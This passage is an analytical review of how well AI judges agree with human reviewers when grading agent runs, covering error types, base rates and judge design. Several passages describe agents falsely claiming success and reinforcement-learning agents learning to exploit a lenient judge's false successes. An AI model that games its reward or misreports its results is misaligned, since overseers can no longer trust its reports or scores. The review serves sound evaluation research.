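High agreement between an AI judge and less specialized annotators may overstate how well the judge would agree with specialists. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares near-experts, who work near a question's topic, with annotators who specialize in it. The automatic scores correlated more closely with the near-experts' assessments. The near-experts were also more likely to defer to the model's answer when it differed from theirs, while the specialists tended to call such differences subjective.

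### Why the unit of judgment changes the result

The next table shows the main results on one scale. For pairs of reports, guessing would be right about half the time, so kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one.

| Study | Unit of judgment | Kappa between experts | Kappa between best judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *ProfBench* | One criterion | 0.91 | about 0.58 |
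| Sharma and colleagues | One criterion | – | about 0.52 |
| Leung and colleagues | One citation (relevance) | – | 0.64 |
| Du and colleagues | Pair of reports | about 0.37 | about 0.43 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Pair of reports | about 0.16 | about 0.36 |

When comparing pairs of reports, the judges agree with experts at least as often as experts agree with each other. In *ProfBench*, where experts agree almost perfectly, the best judge falls well short of that level. A team can therefore most easily show that its judge "matches human agreement" on questions where humans agree least. That claim may be true, but it is little evidence that the judge is accurate.

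Experts agree less when comparing two reports than when checking individual criteria, because a comparison makes them weigh several qualities against each other. Suppose one report contains nine of ten important facts but is hard to follow, while another contains seven and is clear. Two experts could agree on which facts each report contains and which report is clearer, and still prefer different reports. A criterion such as "the report states X" doesn't require this weighing, because whoever wrote the rubric has already decided what matters. High agreement on the criteria therefore doesn't show that they are the right criteria or have the right weights.

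Small disagreements also add up over a whole report, as they do over the subtasks in *HEALTHADMINBENCH*. If a judge and an expert agree on each of ten criteria 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all ten for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of reports.

Real disagreements are probably not independent. One confusing report may cause several, which would leave more of the other reports with none. A judge's verdict on one criterion can also change depending on which others it grades at the same time, as the 2026 paper *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* describes. The judge in *PaperBench* avoids this by grading each requirement separately, which costs more.

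The effect of a disputed criterion depends on how the benchmark uses the verdicts. If it counts the criteria each report meets, one dispute changes a score by only one point out of ten, and errors partly cancel out over many reports. But one point can decide a close comparison between two reports. With the same 90% agreement, if the expert finds that one report meets eight criteria and another meets seven, the judge will rank them correctly 60% of the time, give them equal scores 24% of the time and reverse them 16% of the time. If the expert's counts are eight and five, the judge will rank them correctly 92% of the time.

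If a report had to meet every criterion to pass, the same judge would pass only 35% of the reports that the expert considers complete, about 4% of those that miss one criterion, and almost none that miss three. Agreement on whole reports could still be high if most reports missed several criteria, as with the iPhone runs in *iOSWorld*.

*Mind2Web 2* counts an answer as a full success only if it meets every requirement. The human check covered an average of 24 facts per answer. With 95% agreement on each fact and independent disagreements, about 70% of answers would have at least one disputed fact. Even at the corrected rate of 99%, about 20% would.

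## False successes and false failures

On OSReward, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 agreed with human reviewers on 83.9% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 83.3%. But the published rates imply that GPT-5.2 wrongly passed about 45 runs and wrongly failed about 119, while Gemini wrongly passed about 151 and wrongly failed about 20. A developer choosing between them would need to know which kind of mistake does more damage.

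### The errors of 27 judges

OSReward's 1,019 runs come from agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models. The final labels are 440 successes and 579 failures. All three annotators agreed on 75% of the runs they labeled, and senior reviewers settled the other 282. OSReward reports a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797 for the annotators. With two possible labels and 75% unanimity, the standard formula gives at most about 0.67, so the initial labels were less consistent than the reported figure suggests.

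Each judge received the instruction, the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots. The table shows seven of the 27 judges and the average of all of them.

| Judge | Accuracy | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 12.8% | 19.1% |
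| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% |
| Average of 27 judges | 83.8% | 23.2% | 6.9% |

Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only two runs. Of the 27 judges, 23 were lenient, meaning that the share of failures they passed was larger than the share of successes they rejected. The exceptions were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

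Sun and colleagues report three false successes for every false failure across judges, and about two among the strongest judges. The rates for all 27 judges imply a ratio of about 4.5 to one, so the three-to-one figure may come from a subset of them. The benchmark has more failures than successes, which gives judges more chances to report a false success. With equal numbers of each, the ratio would be about 3.4 to one for all 27 judges and 1.2 to one for Opus 4.8.

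The team also sorted the wrong verdicts by type and found that two-thirds of them accepted an unfinished task. In one such run, the agent was supposed to run "git status", but the command never appeared in the terminal. Sun and colleagues call accepting unfinished tasks the leading error of every judge, but that can't be true of GPT-5.2, because false successes of all kinds make up only about 27% of its errors.

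Eight judges were also lenient on OSWorld, where 88% of their errors were false successes even though most of the runs had succeeded. Each error was a disagreement with OSWorld's own scripts, so the scripts may have been wrong in some cases.

### Correct answers that the agent never checked

Part of the judges' leniency could come from the rule that fails a run if the agent never checked its answer, even when the answer is correct. A reviewer who graded only the answer would pass some of these runs, and the judges' passes would count as correct.

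The judges' prompt contains the same rule, so a judge that passes such a run has failed to follow its instructions. But the rule is hard to apply when the judge sees only the last five screenshots. If an agent read a price 20 steps before the end, the judge can learn this only from the agent's text.

Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the 579 failures depend on this rule. If the rule alone explained why Opus 4.8 makes more false successes than false failures, it would have to account for about 25 of the model's 64 false successes. For the average judge, it would have to account for about 105 of 135. The rule might therefore explain the slight leniency of the best judges, but probably not the leniency of the rest.

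### The hard subset

OSReward-Hard is a subset of 284 especially difficult runs, 86 successes and 198 failures. The best judge, Opus 4.8, was right on 69.7% of them, the same score a judge would get by always answering "fail". The average judge was right on 52%, and GPT-4o marked 83% of the failed runs as successes.

Accuracy penalizes lenient judges more than strict ones here because 70% of the runs are failures. On balanced accuracy, a judge that always answers "fail" scores 50%, Opus 4.8 scores 69.7%, and Sonnet 4.6 scores 68.1%, although Sonnet's ordinary accuracy is 59.2%.

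It is unclear to what extent the team chose these runs because judges had failed on them. According to the appendix, the candidates came "mostly" from runs that had divided the annotators, and senior reviewers re-examined each one. But there were 373 candidates and only 282 disputed runs, so at least 91 candidates must have come from elsewhere, and the appendix doesn't explain why the team chose them.

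The judges' errors are also concentrated in this subset. Based on the published scores, the average judge was wrong on 48% of the hard runs but 4% of the other 735. GPT-4o made about 172 of its 194 errors on the hard runs. Runs that divide people tend to be hard for judges too, but a concentration this strong suggests that judges' mistakes may have influenced the selection. If they did, the 52% underestimates judges' accuracy on runs that people find difficult. The subset is still useful for studying why judges make mistakes.

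### Why judges accept failed runs

Sun and colleagues retested some of the judges with parts of the evidence removed or changed, to find out what judges rely on.

| Change | Effect on average accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | Falls 7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove the reasoning but keep the actions | Falls 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Use different screenshots, or remove the marks showing clicks | Falls by less than half a point, if at all | 5% to 7% |
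| Rerun the judge on the same evidence with random sampling | Little change | 6% to 9% |

Varying the number of screenshots from one to 16 changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. The team concludes that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, which would explain why they can pass an unfinished task when the agent ends by confidently claiming success.

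That explanation is plausible, but the test shows only that the text is useful to judges, not that it misleads them. The text includes what the agent typed and, on websites, the answer it gave the user, which a judge may need to grade the run. The loss on web runs was several times the average. A more direct test would remove only the agent's claim of success and count how many false successes disappeared.

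Every version of the test also kept at least one screenshot, so it can't show how well a judge would do without seeing the screen. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on that in *Just Do It!?*. They gave desktop agents tasks that an agent should question or refuse, such as protecting confidential files by letting every user edit them. They then used o4-mini to judge whether the agent had carried out the undesired action.

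On 48 runs, the judge disagreed with the human majority seven times when it received only the agent's reasoning and actions. When it also received a text outline of each screen, it disagreed three times, and the number of runs it wrongly marked as complete fell from five to two. The sample is small, and the team chose this setup after comparing six on the same runs.

The two studies suggest that a judge needs some evidence from the screen but gains little from more screenshots once it has the agent's full text. Additional screenshots helped Wang and colleagues' simple phone judge more, as it lost seven points when it received only the last one. An agent's reasoning often describes earlier screens, so a judge that can read it may need fewer screenshots.

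### Repeating the verdict or adding judges

Giving the judge different screenshots changed no more verdicts than rerunning it on the same ones. These random changes mostly cancel out in an agent's average score, but they remain in the individual labels that developers use for training.

A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, and it cost several times as much. The strongest judges tend to make the same mistakes, and kappa between pairs of them is about 0.71. If two judges with that kappa are each right 90% of the time, both will be wrong on about 3% of runs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

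On 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict. This is weak evidence that the judges are accurate, because a pool of one judge that passes every run and one that fails every run would reach 100%.

More reasoning brought small gains, from 2.8 points for the weak Qwen3-VL-8B down to 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### What a verdict is worth when successes are rare

Even a judge with a low false-success rate can give mostly wrong passes if the agent seldom succeeds. Suppose the agent succeeds on a share p of runs, and the judge passes a share r of the successes and a share f of the failures. Then

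precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

For GPT-4o, r is 96.8% and f is 31.0%. At OSReward's success rate of 43%, its precision is 0.416 / (0.416 + 0.177), or 70%. At a success rate of 10%, its precision falls to 0.097 / (0.097 + 0.279), or 26%. The next table applies the same calculation to three judges and also shows how often their "fail" verdicts are correct.

| Judge | True success rate | Passes that are correct | "Fail" verdicts that are correct | Success rate according to the judge |
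|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 26% | 99% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 70% | 97% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 93% | 84% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 48% | 99% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 86% | 93% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 97% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 51% | 97% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 88% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 97% | 46% | 60% |

When only one run in ten succeeds, more than half of the most accurate judge's "pass" verdicts are wrong. GPT-5.2 is much stricter but only slightly more precise, because it also rejects many of the few runs that succeed. When the agent succeeds on 80% of runs, more than half of GPT-5.2's "fail" verdicts are wrong.

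These figures again assume that a judge's error rates stay the same as the success rate changes.

### Which error costs more

When developers select runs to train on, a false success usually does more harm than a false failure. If an agent succeeds on 10% of 10,000 attempts, filtering them with Opus 4.8 as the judge would keep about 911 successes and 999 failures. Filtering with GPT-5.2 would keep about 730 successes and 702 failures.

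In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such filtering on 15,110 Android runs. Two agents did worse after training on all the runs. When they trained only on runs that the team's own judge had passed, their success rates on AndroidWorld rose by 6.9 and 5.0 percentage points. The unfiltered set contained every successful run, so the failed runs in it probably caused the harm.

Filtering with either of two older judges helped less. But the new judge also rejected fewer successes than the older ones did on a benchmark of 1,409 runs labeled by scripts, so part of its advantage may come from avoiding false failures. Sun and colleagues found that judges sometimes reject a success because the agent took an unexpected route or a detour, so a strict filter could remove the examples that show an agent how to recover from a mistake.

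In reinforcement learning, the simplest theory treats the two errors as equally harmful. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, the agent's average reward is

f + (r − f) × p.

Raising the true success rate p therefore increases the reward in proportion to r − f. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the same multiplier for training methods that score each attempt relative to others in a group. The multiplier is 0.66 for GPT-4o, 0.65 for GPT-5.2, and 0.80 for Opus 4.8. In this theory, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are about equally good sources of reward despite their opposite errors.

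The theory leaves out the possibility that an agent learns to exploit the judge. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) argues that false successes are more closely tied to this problem than false failures are, because they give a high reward to behavior that doesn't solve the task. Repeated rewards are enough to lead the agent to this behavior, even if it doesn't know how the judge works. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reviews studies in which training tolerated random errors fairly well. But in controlled arithmetic experiments, systematic false successes led to results ranging from early plateaus to collapse.

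An agent can't exploit false failures in this way, but too many of them make rewards rare. If a judge marks every attempt at a task as failed, a training method that compares those attempts with each other learns nothing from them.

Li and colleagues also trained two phone agents with rewards from different judges. The error rates below come from their script-labeled benchmark, and the last two columns show success on AndroidWorld.

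| Judge that supplied the reward | False-success rate | False-failure rate | Smaller agent | Larger agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 3% | 74% | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI with Qwen3-VL-235B | 12% | 29% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 11% | 31% | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-235B | 6% | 18% | 51.3% | 54.7% |

SEAgent is very strict. The smaller agent learned slightly more from it than from ZeroGUI, and the larger agent learned slightly less. ZeroGUI and the smaller version of OS-Themis have almost the same error rates, yet OS-Themis produced better agents. This fits the idea that training depends on which runs a judge gets wrong as well as how many. But each result seems to come from a single training run, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

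*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that high recall alone didn't make a judge's rewards useful in its coding experiments, but cautions that these results don't establish that false successes are inherently more harmful than false failures. The case for avoiding false successes in reinforcement learning is strongest when the agent can repeatedly exploit the same mistake.

A false success and a false failure cancel out in an agent's reported success rate, so neither error is worse for reporting a score. With Opus 4.8 as the judge, the two errors would balance for an agent that truly succeeds on about 56% of runs. This balance point would be 91% for GPT-4o and 22% for GPT-5.2. A judge overstates the success rates of agents below its balance point, as GPT-4o did on AgentRewardBench, and understates those of agents above it.

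Before releasing a product, a team has to weigh the harm from releasing a bad version against the harm from delaying a good one. If accepting a faulty patch does nine times as much harm as holding back a sound one, the team should accept the judge's passes only if at least 90% of them are correct. Google's patch judge has a precision of 65%, well below that threshold.

Some products also use a judge to decide whether the agent should try again. Li and colleagues allowed up to three attempts at each task, stopping when the judge passed one, and success rates rose by 8.6 and 5.8 points. False successes limit the benefit. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success and the agent keeps trying until GPT-4o passes one, the accepted attempt is correct only 26% of the time, however many attempts are allowed. With Opus 4.8 as the judge, the figure is 48%. A false failure leads to an extra attempt,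 which may be harmless when the agent is looking up a fact but not when it has already paid for an order.

### Making a judge stricter

Requiring both of two judges to pass a run can't increase false successes, but it may reject more true successes. Two judges with Opus 4.8's error rates and a kappa of 0.71 would both pass at most about 5% of failed runs, compared with 11% for one judge. This requirement would reject between 9% and 18% of successful runs.

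*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) measured a similar trade-off with three judges. Requiring all three to pass a proof, instead of a majority, raised precision from 74% to 86% and lowered recall from 91% to 78%. In a separate test, precision rose by less, from 78% to 86%.

Adding judges eventually stops helping. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) compares every possible group drawn from six judges on 492 database queries. A group accepted a query only if all its members approved it. Groups of two or three strong judges did slightly better than the best judge alone. In larger groups, each additional judge could veto a good query, and most groups became very strict.

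A team can also make the judge stricter by raising the score that a run needs to pass. Rosset and colleagues' process score is the points an agent earns divided by the maximum for the rubric criteria that apply. Even with a high threshold, an average can hide a decisive failure. An agent asked to place an order could meet nine of ten equally weighted criteria and score 90% without placing it.

Requiring every step to succeed can make a judge reject successful runs. The OS-Themis judge divides a run into milestones, checks each one, and then considers the run as a whole. When Li and colleagues removed the final whole-run review and passed only runs in which every milestone had succeeded, recall fell from 82.3% to 5.0% and precision fell from 92.8% to 89.7%. Agents often fail at an intermediate step and then recover, so a strict rule should apply to the results the user asked for rather than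 to every step.

Adding a reviewer model that looked for overlooked flaws cut the false-success rate from about 15% to 6% but raised the false-failure rate from 12% to 18%. When Li and colleagues told the reviewer to make constructive suggestions instead, the rates were 11% and 14%. The wording of a judge's role can therefore change its balance of false successes and false failures. Upgrading the judge's model can also change that balance.

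Training can make a judge stricter too. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd-9B on about 97,000 examples from runs on which strong judges had nearly all agreed, then trained it further on false successes. Its false-success rate on OSReward fell from 40% to 14%, while its false-failure rate rose from 1% to 13%. Judging the whole benchmark with it costs about $1.36, compared with $45 for GPT-5.5. Because the training labels came from other judges, the model may have learned the mistakes those judges share.

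A judge that is allowed to abstain doesn't have to pass or fail a run on weak evidence. *VeriCUA* divides requirements into mandatory and optional ones and passes a run only if it finds evidence, other than the agent's own claim of success, for every mandatory one. It fails a run only if separate checks contradict a requirement. If neither condition is met, it gives no verdict.

The *VeriCUA* judge decided 82% of runs on AndroidWorld and matched the benchmark's scripts on 95.1% of those. With abstentions counted as failures, its false-success rate was 7.7%, half the 15.4% of an ordinary judge using the same model. On OSWorld it decided 78% of runs, with 88.7% accuracy, and its false-success rate was 13.9%, compared with 27.9% for the ordinary judge. Abstaining accounts for only part of the improvement, because the *VeriCUA* judge could also inspect the machine.

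Undecided runs matter most when a team is measuring a success rate. The published figures imply that about 70% of undecided runs on AndroidWorld were failures, but only about half on OSWorld. Counting every undecided OSWorld run as a failure would mislabel about half of them, so people would need to review at least a sample of the undecided runs.

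## How agreement varies with field, task length and difficulty

Kappa between AI judges and people ranges from 0.12, for a judge of code patches at Meta, to 0.86, for two judges of circuit descriptions. The next table compares the main results.

| Field | Items | Who labeled them | Share that succeeded | Judge | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Lù and colleagues, 1,106 runs | Six experts | 27% | GPT-4o | 86% | 0.66 |
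| Web | Xue and colleagues, 1,800 runs | At least two people per run | 39% | WebJudge with o4-mini | 86% | 0.69 |
| Web | Rosset and colleagues, 106 runs | At least two people per run, in two stages | 16% | WebJudge with o4-mini | 64% | 0.26 |
| Desktop | *CUARewardBench*, 272 runs | The benchmark's annotators | 51% | GLM-4.5V | 82% | 0.64 |
| Phone | Wang and colleagues, 931 runs | Two to four graduate students per run | 53% | Simple method with Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 0.82 |
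| Phone | Jang and colleagues, 128 runs | One of four annotators per run | 41% | GPT-5.4 Mini | 89% | 0.77 |
| Web, phone and desktop | Sun and colleagues, 1,019 runs | Three annotators per run, plus senior reviewers | 43% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | about 0.79 |
| Code | Shi and colleagues, 115 patches | Three engineers | 38% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.57 |
| Code | Maddila and colleagues, 244 patches | Meta engineers | 23% | Small Llama-based model | 48% | 0.12 |
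| Research | *ProfBench*, 7,347 criteria | Professionals in each field | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | about 0.58 |
| Research | Khan and colleagues, 62 descriptions | Two graduate students | – | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 94% | 0.86 |

Accuracy differs by 22 points between the two WebJudge rows, although both use the same judge, the same underlying model and tasks from the same benchmark. The two code rows differ by 30 points. Both gaps are wider than the 13 points between the best phone result and the best code result, so the results don't support ranking phone runs as the easiest to judge and patches as the hardest.

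Different base rates explain only a little of this variation. If half the items in every set had succeeded and the judges had kept the same error rates, kappa would rise from 0.26 to about 0.48 in Rosset and colleagues' row and change by less than 0.1 in each of the other rows with available error rates.

The standards for success, the agents and the judges probably affect agreement more than field, task length or difficulty. Google's raters could fail a patch for its design, while Jang and colleagues' annotators checked iPhone runs against a rubric that the judge also had. Rosset and colleagues' runs came from a small agent that often made false claims. The judges range from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.8. On Sun and colleagues' runs alone, 27 judges differed by up to 20 points.

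### Using the same judges in several fields

Comparisons that keep the judge fixed are more informative. Sun and colleagues ran the same judges on existing phone, web and desktop benchmarks and compared their verdicts with those of each benchmark's own scripts. Every judge matched the scripts most often on phones and least often on desktops. The best judges agreed with the scripts on close to 90% of phone runs, 84% of web runs and about three quarters of desktop runs. On the team's own set of hard runs, which humans labeled, phones were again the easiest platform to judge and Windows was the hardest.

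The scripts vary in accuracy, though, and even a perfect judge would disagree with a script that is wrong. In earlier studies, scripts matched human labels on 94.6% of AndroidWorld runs but only 77% of WebArena runs. Some of the difference in agreement between phone and web tasks may therefore come from the scripts.

Two individual models also judged phone runs more accurately. GPT-5-mini was right on 90.8% of Wang and colleagues' phone runs and 86.1% of Sun and colleagues' mixed set. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 90.9% and 87.0%, respectively. The two studies used different prompts and labeling rules, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison within one study.

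Judges' accuracy also varies within a field. The best phone judge's accuracy differed by ten points between two source benchmarks labeled by the same group of annotators. GLM-4.5V's accuracy on desktop runs ranged from 73% to 94%, depending on the application. Phone runs are often around a dozen steps long, while desktop runs can reach a hundred, so some of the apparent difference between fields could be due to length.

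### Long runs and failed runs

Judges seem to make more mistakes on long runs. Sun and colleagues pooled eight judges' verdicts on OSWorld and found that accuracy fell from 76% on shorter runs to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps. Wrong passes rose from 20% to 37%, apparently as a share of all runs. The team thinks this is because the last five screenshots aren't enough to confirm that a long task is complete.

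But failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, and most judges are worse at recognizing failures. Accuracy can therefore fall with length even if length makes no run harder to judge. Suppose that 30% of short runs and 80% of long runs fail, and that each judge keeps its error rates from OSReward:

| Judge | Accuracy on short runs | Accuracy on long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (lenient) | 88% | 75% |
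| Claude Opus 4.8 (balanced) | 90% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 (strict) | 79% | 88% |

The same change in failures makes the lenient judge look worse on long runs and the strict judge look better.

The higher failure rate on longer tasks could account for most of the drop in agreement on OSWorld. If the eight judges passed 60% of failed runs at every task length, an increase in failed runs from 33% to 62% of all runs would raise wrong passes from 20% to 37%. To separate the effect of length from that of the failure rate, researchers need to compare failed runs across task lengths, and do the same for successful runs. They also need human labels rather than scripted checks, because whoever writes the script has more chances to make a mistake on a long task.

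Studies with human labels give mixed results for longer runs. On Operator's longer web runs, WebJudge's agreement with human labels held up better than that of the two judges from 2024. All three judges graded the same runs, but a lenient judge would still lose more accuracy than a strict one as failures became more common. The method chosen in *EVIDENT* agreed with people at least 89% of the time at every length. *CUARewardBench* excludes long runs, so it doesn't measure agreement on them.

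Only 12 of Wang and colleagues' phone runs had more than 48 screens. The simple method with GPT-5-mini judged 10 of them correctly when it received 48 evenly spaced screenshots, and 11 when the team chose screenshots around informative actions, such as typing or switching apps. There is no sign of a collapse in accuracy, but 12 runs are too few to rule out a large drop.

Showing the judge more screenshots from a long run can also reduce the detail in each one. With the total number of pixels held constant, GPT-5-mini was right on 90.3% of runs when given 12 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.7% when given up to 192 tiny ones.

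### Labeling progress in OSWorld-Pro

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) provides human labels for every step of 305 much longer desktop runs. The runs average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. NVIDIA's researchers split each task into subgoals, nine on average, that the agent has to complete in order.

One example task has four subgoals: open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working toward, whether it was possible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. Labeling a single run took 5 to 20 hours. A reviewer also labeled each run before seeing the annotator's work, which gives a human score to compare with the judge's.

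The judge received the entire run, including every screenshot, in one request. Of the models the team tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large. The table compares a second person with the largest and smallest of these models, both at maximum reasoning effort. The first four rows are macro F1 scores, and the last is the percentage of subgoals on which the final verdicts matched.

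| Question | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the step aimed at this subgoal? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Did the agent ever complete the subgoal? | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.2% |

Sol did almost as well as a second person on the last question, which is closest to an ordinary judgment of whether the agent succeeded. About 65% of subgoals were completed, so Sol's 94.1% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.87, compared with about 0.90 for the second person. A judge can therefore agree closely with people on long runs when it has all the evidence and a list of specific things to check.

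Annotators corrected that list of subgoals by hand, and the team kept only tasks with the highest rating for clarity. The human score may be slightly too high, because annotators revised their labels after reading reviewers' comments. The validation doesn't compare short runs with long ones, so Sol could still have been less accurate on a run of 149 steps than on one of 20.

High agreement with people on individual subgoals also doesn't guarantee high agreement on the whole task. With nine subgoals and independent errors, a judge that is right on 94.1% of subgoals would get all nine right in about 58% of runs. The study validates the average share of subgoals completed, not a pass or fail for the whole task. Sol's estimate of that share differed from the human label by an average of seven percentage points, while a second person's differed by four.

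Failure also makes a run longer. Agents spent an average of 6.2 steps on subgoals they completed, 18.7 on those where they made progress but never finished, and 18.8 on those that turned out to be impossible.

### Hard tasks and hard verdicts

A hard task can produce a run that is easy to judge. If an agent has to combine data from four applications and never opens the second, any reviewer who checks will see that it failed. By contrast, Sun and colleagues describe a spreadsheet run in which the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source figures on the screen were not zero. Entering a formula isn't especially difficult, but the run looks finished unless the judge checks the result. Their judges were more likely to miss failures that depend on reading the screen than planning failures, which are usually apparent from the agent's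 text.

*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a small test of how agreement varies with the agent's ability. Its 58 tasks, all in Chinese, require an agent to arrange rides for a simulated customer of a ride-hailing service. The team ran 24 models on the tasks and sorted the models into four tiers by capability. Three AI judges each graded every run three times, and a run passed if at least two judges each passed it at least twice.

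One annotator then graded 75 randomly chosen runs without knowing the panel's verdicts or which model produced each run. The annotator had the same rubric and final system state as the judges. The panel and the annotator agreed on 68 runs (90.7%), with a kappa of 0.81.

| Tier of the agent's model | Runs | Agreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (strongest) | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| B | 17 | 17 | 100% |
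| C | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| D (weakest) | 23 | 20 | 87% |

All seven disagreements fell in the two weaker tiers. If they were scattered at random among the 75 runs, this would happen only about 2% of the time, so the difference between stronger and weaker models is probably real. Its size is very uncertain, because true agreement could be as low as 89% for the stronger half and as high as 92% for the weaker half. The difference between tiers C and D is too small to interpret, since one more disagreement in tier D would nearly close it.

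All the models attempted the same tasks, so harder tasks probably do not explain the lower agreement on weaker models. Agreement may be lower because weaker models leave messier runs, with partly correct bookings or repeated attempts. Five of the seven disagreements were false failures, so the panel was not simply too willing to pass failed runs.

Agreement in *iOSWorld* was higher for Claude Opus 4.6 than for two smaller models, which fits the pattern in *RideWay*. But WebJudge's kappa was about the same for the two strongest web agents as for most of the weaker ones.

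### Where people disagree

AI judges do worse on items that people disagree about, as Google's judge did on disputed patches and the OSReward judges did on the hard subset. The Google result covers only 115 patches, but it is the cleaner evidence, because judges' mistakes may have influenced which runs went into OSReward's hard subset.

The panel in *RideWay* weakly fits the same pattern. The annotator agreed with 57 of the panel's 61 unanimous verdicts and 11 of its 14 split ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

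Human disagreement does not explain ten of the Google judge's 25 errors, because all three raters had labeled those patches the same way. Eight of the ten were false successes. Excluding the disputed patches removes most of the judge's false successes, but the judge still passes 8 of 46 invalid patches.

In OSReward, the errors outside the hard subset depend on the judge. The published rates imply that Opus 4.8 made only about 17 errors on the 735 runs outside that subset. On the same runs, GPT-5.2 passed almost none of the failures but rejected about 59 of the 354 successes. A high threshold for success seems to explain GPT-5.2's errors better than ambiguity in the runs does.

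A phone run that is hard for one model to judge may also not be hard for another. Wang and colleagues found 48 runs that most judging methods got wrong with GPT-5-mini and 78 that most got wrong with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but only 22 runs were in both groups. They suggest that these 22 are ambiguous. Some may be, but the models may have misjudged others because both tend to accept a screen that merely looks right.

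Most of the other runs reflect each model's tendency toward particular errors. Of GPT-5-mini's 48 errors, 30 were false failures, while 71 of Qwen's 78 were false successes. In 27 cases Qwen overlooked a condition, such as that a parking lot be the "nearest", and in another 27 it accepted a partly completed task.

*OSWorld-Pro* gives the clearest example of judges failing on questions where people agree. Sol did worst on whether a subgoal was possible and whether a step made progress. People also agreed least on these two questions, though kappa between people was still 0.85 and 0.87. The team suspects that these questions are more subjective, but when people agree this closely, subjectivity can't explain most of the gap between Sol and a second person.

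More reasoning made Sol worse at recognizing impossible subgoals. Annotators marked the subgoal as impossible on 15.3% of steps, while Sol did so on 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. Longer reasoning may generate more ways the agent could still succeed, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

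## Designing a judge that agrees with reviewers more often

A judge's accuracy depends partly on what evidence the model receives, the order it comes in, and what the model must establish before passing a run. Rosset and colleagues describe their procedure, the Universal Verifier, in enough detail to follow it through a single task.

### The Universal Verifier on one task

The task is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and then buy it on Amazon.

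The judge writes a rubric from the instruction before it receives anything from the run. The criteria here are that the agent identifies the right face wash, finds it on Amazon, and takes the purchase as far as payment but no further. An early version wrote the rubric and scored the run in one request, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

The judge then scores the run using only the text of the agent's actions. Next, it rates the screenshots one at a time for relevance to each criterion. In this run, the tenth screenshot scored 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the other criteria, while the last one scored 10 for the purchase. The judge keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion, so a page from early in a long run can still count as evidence.

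The judge then uses that evidence to score the rubric again. Where the screenshots contradict the agent's account, the judge relies on the screenshots, and a gap between the two scores can reveal a false claim. The agent in this run lost a point because it had copied the brand name Cardon as "Caron". In another run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, although the figure in the abstract the agent had opened was 2.8%.

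The judge uses a separate request to check for side effects, because a rubric can't list every unwanted action in advance. It then gives a process score and a pass or fail for the outcome. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model requests, though many of them can run at the same time.

Even with all this care, it can still be unclear what the task requires. The user said to buy the face wash, but the rubric requires the agent to stop before paying. AgentRewardBench's experts failed the agent that left the cereal in the cart, but a similar rubric might have given that agent credit.

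### Invented criteria and errors counted twice

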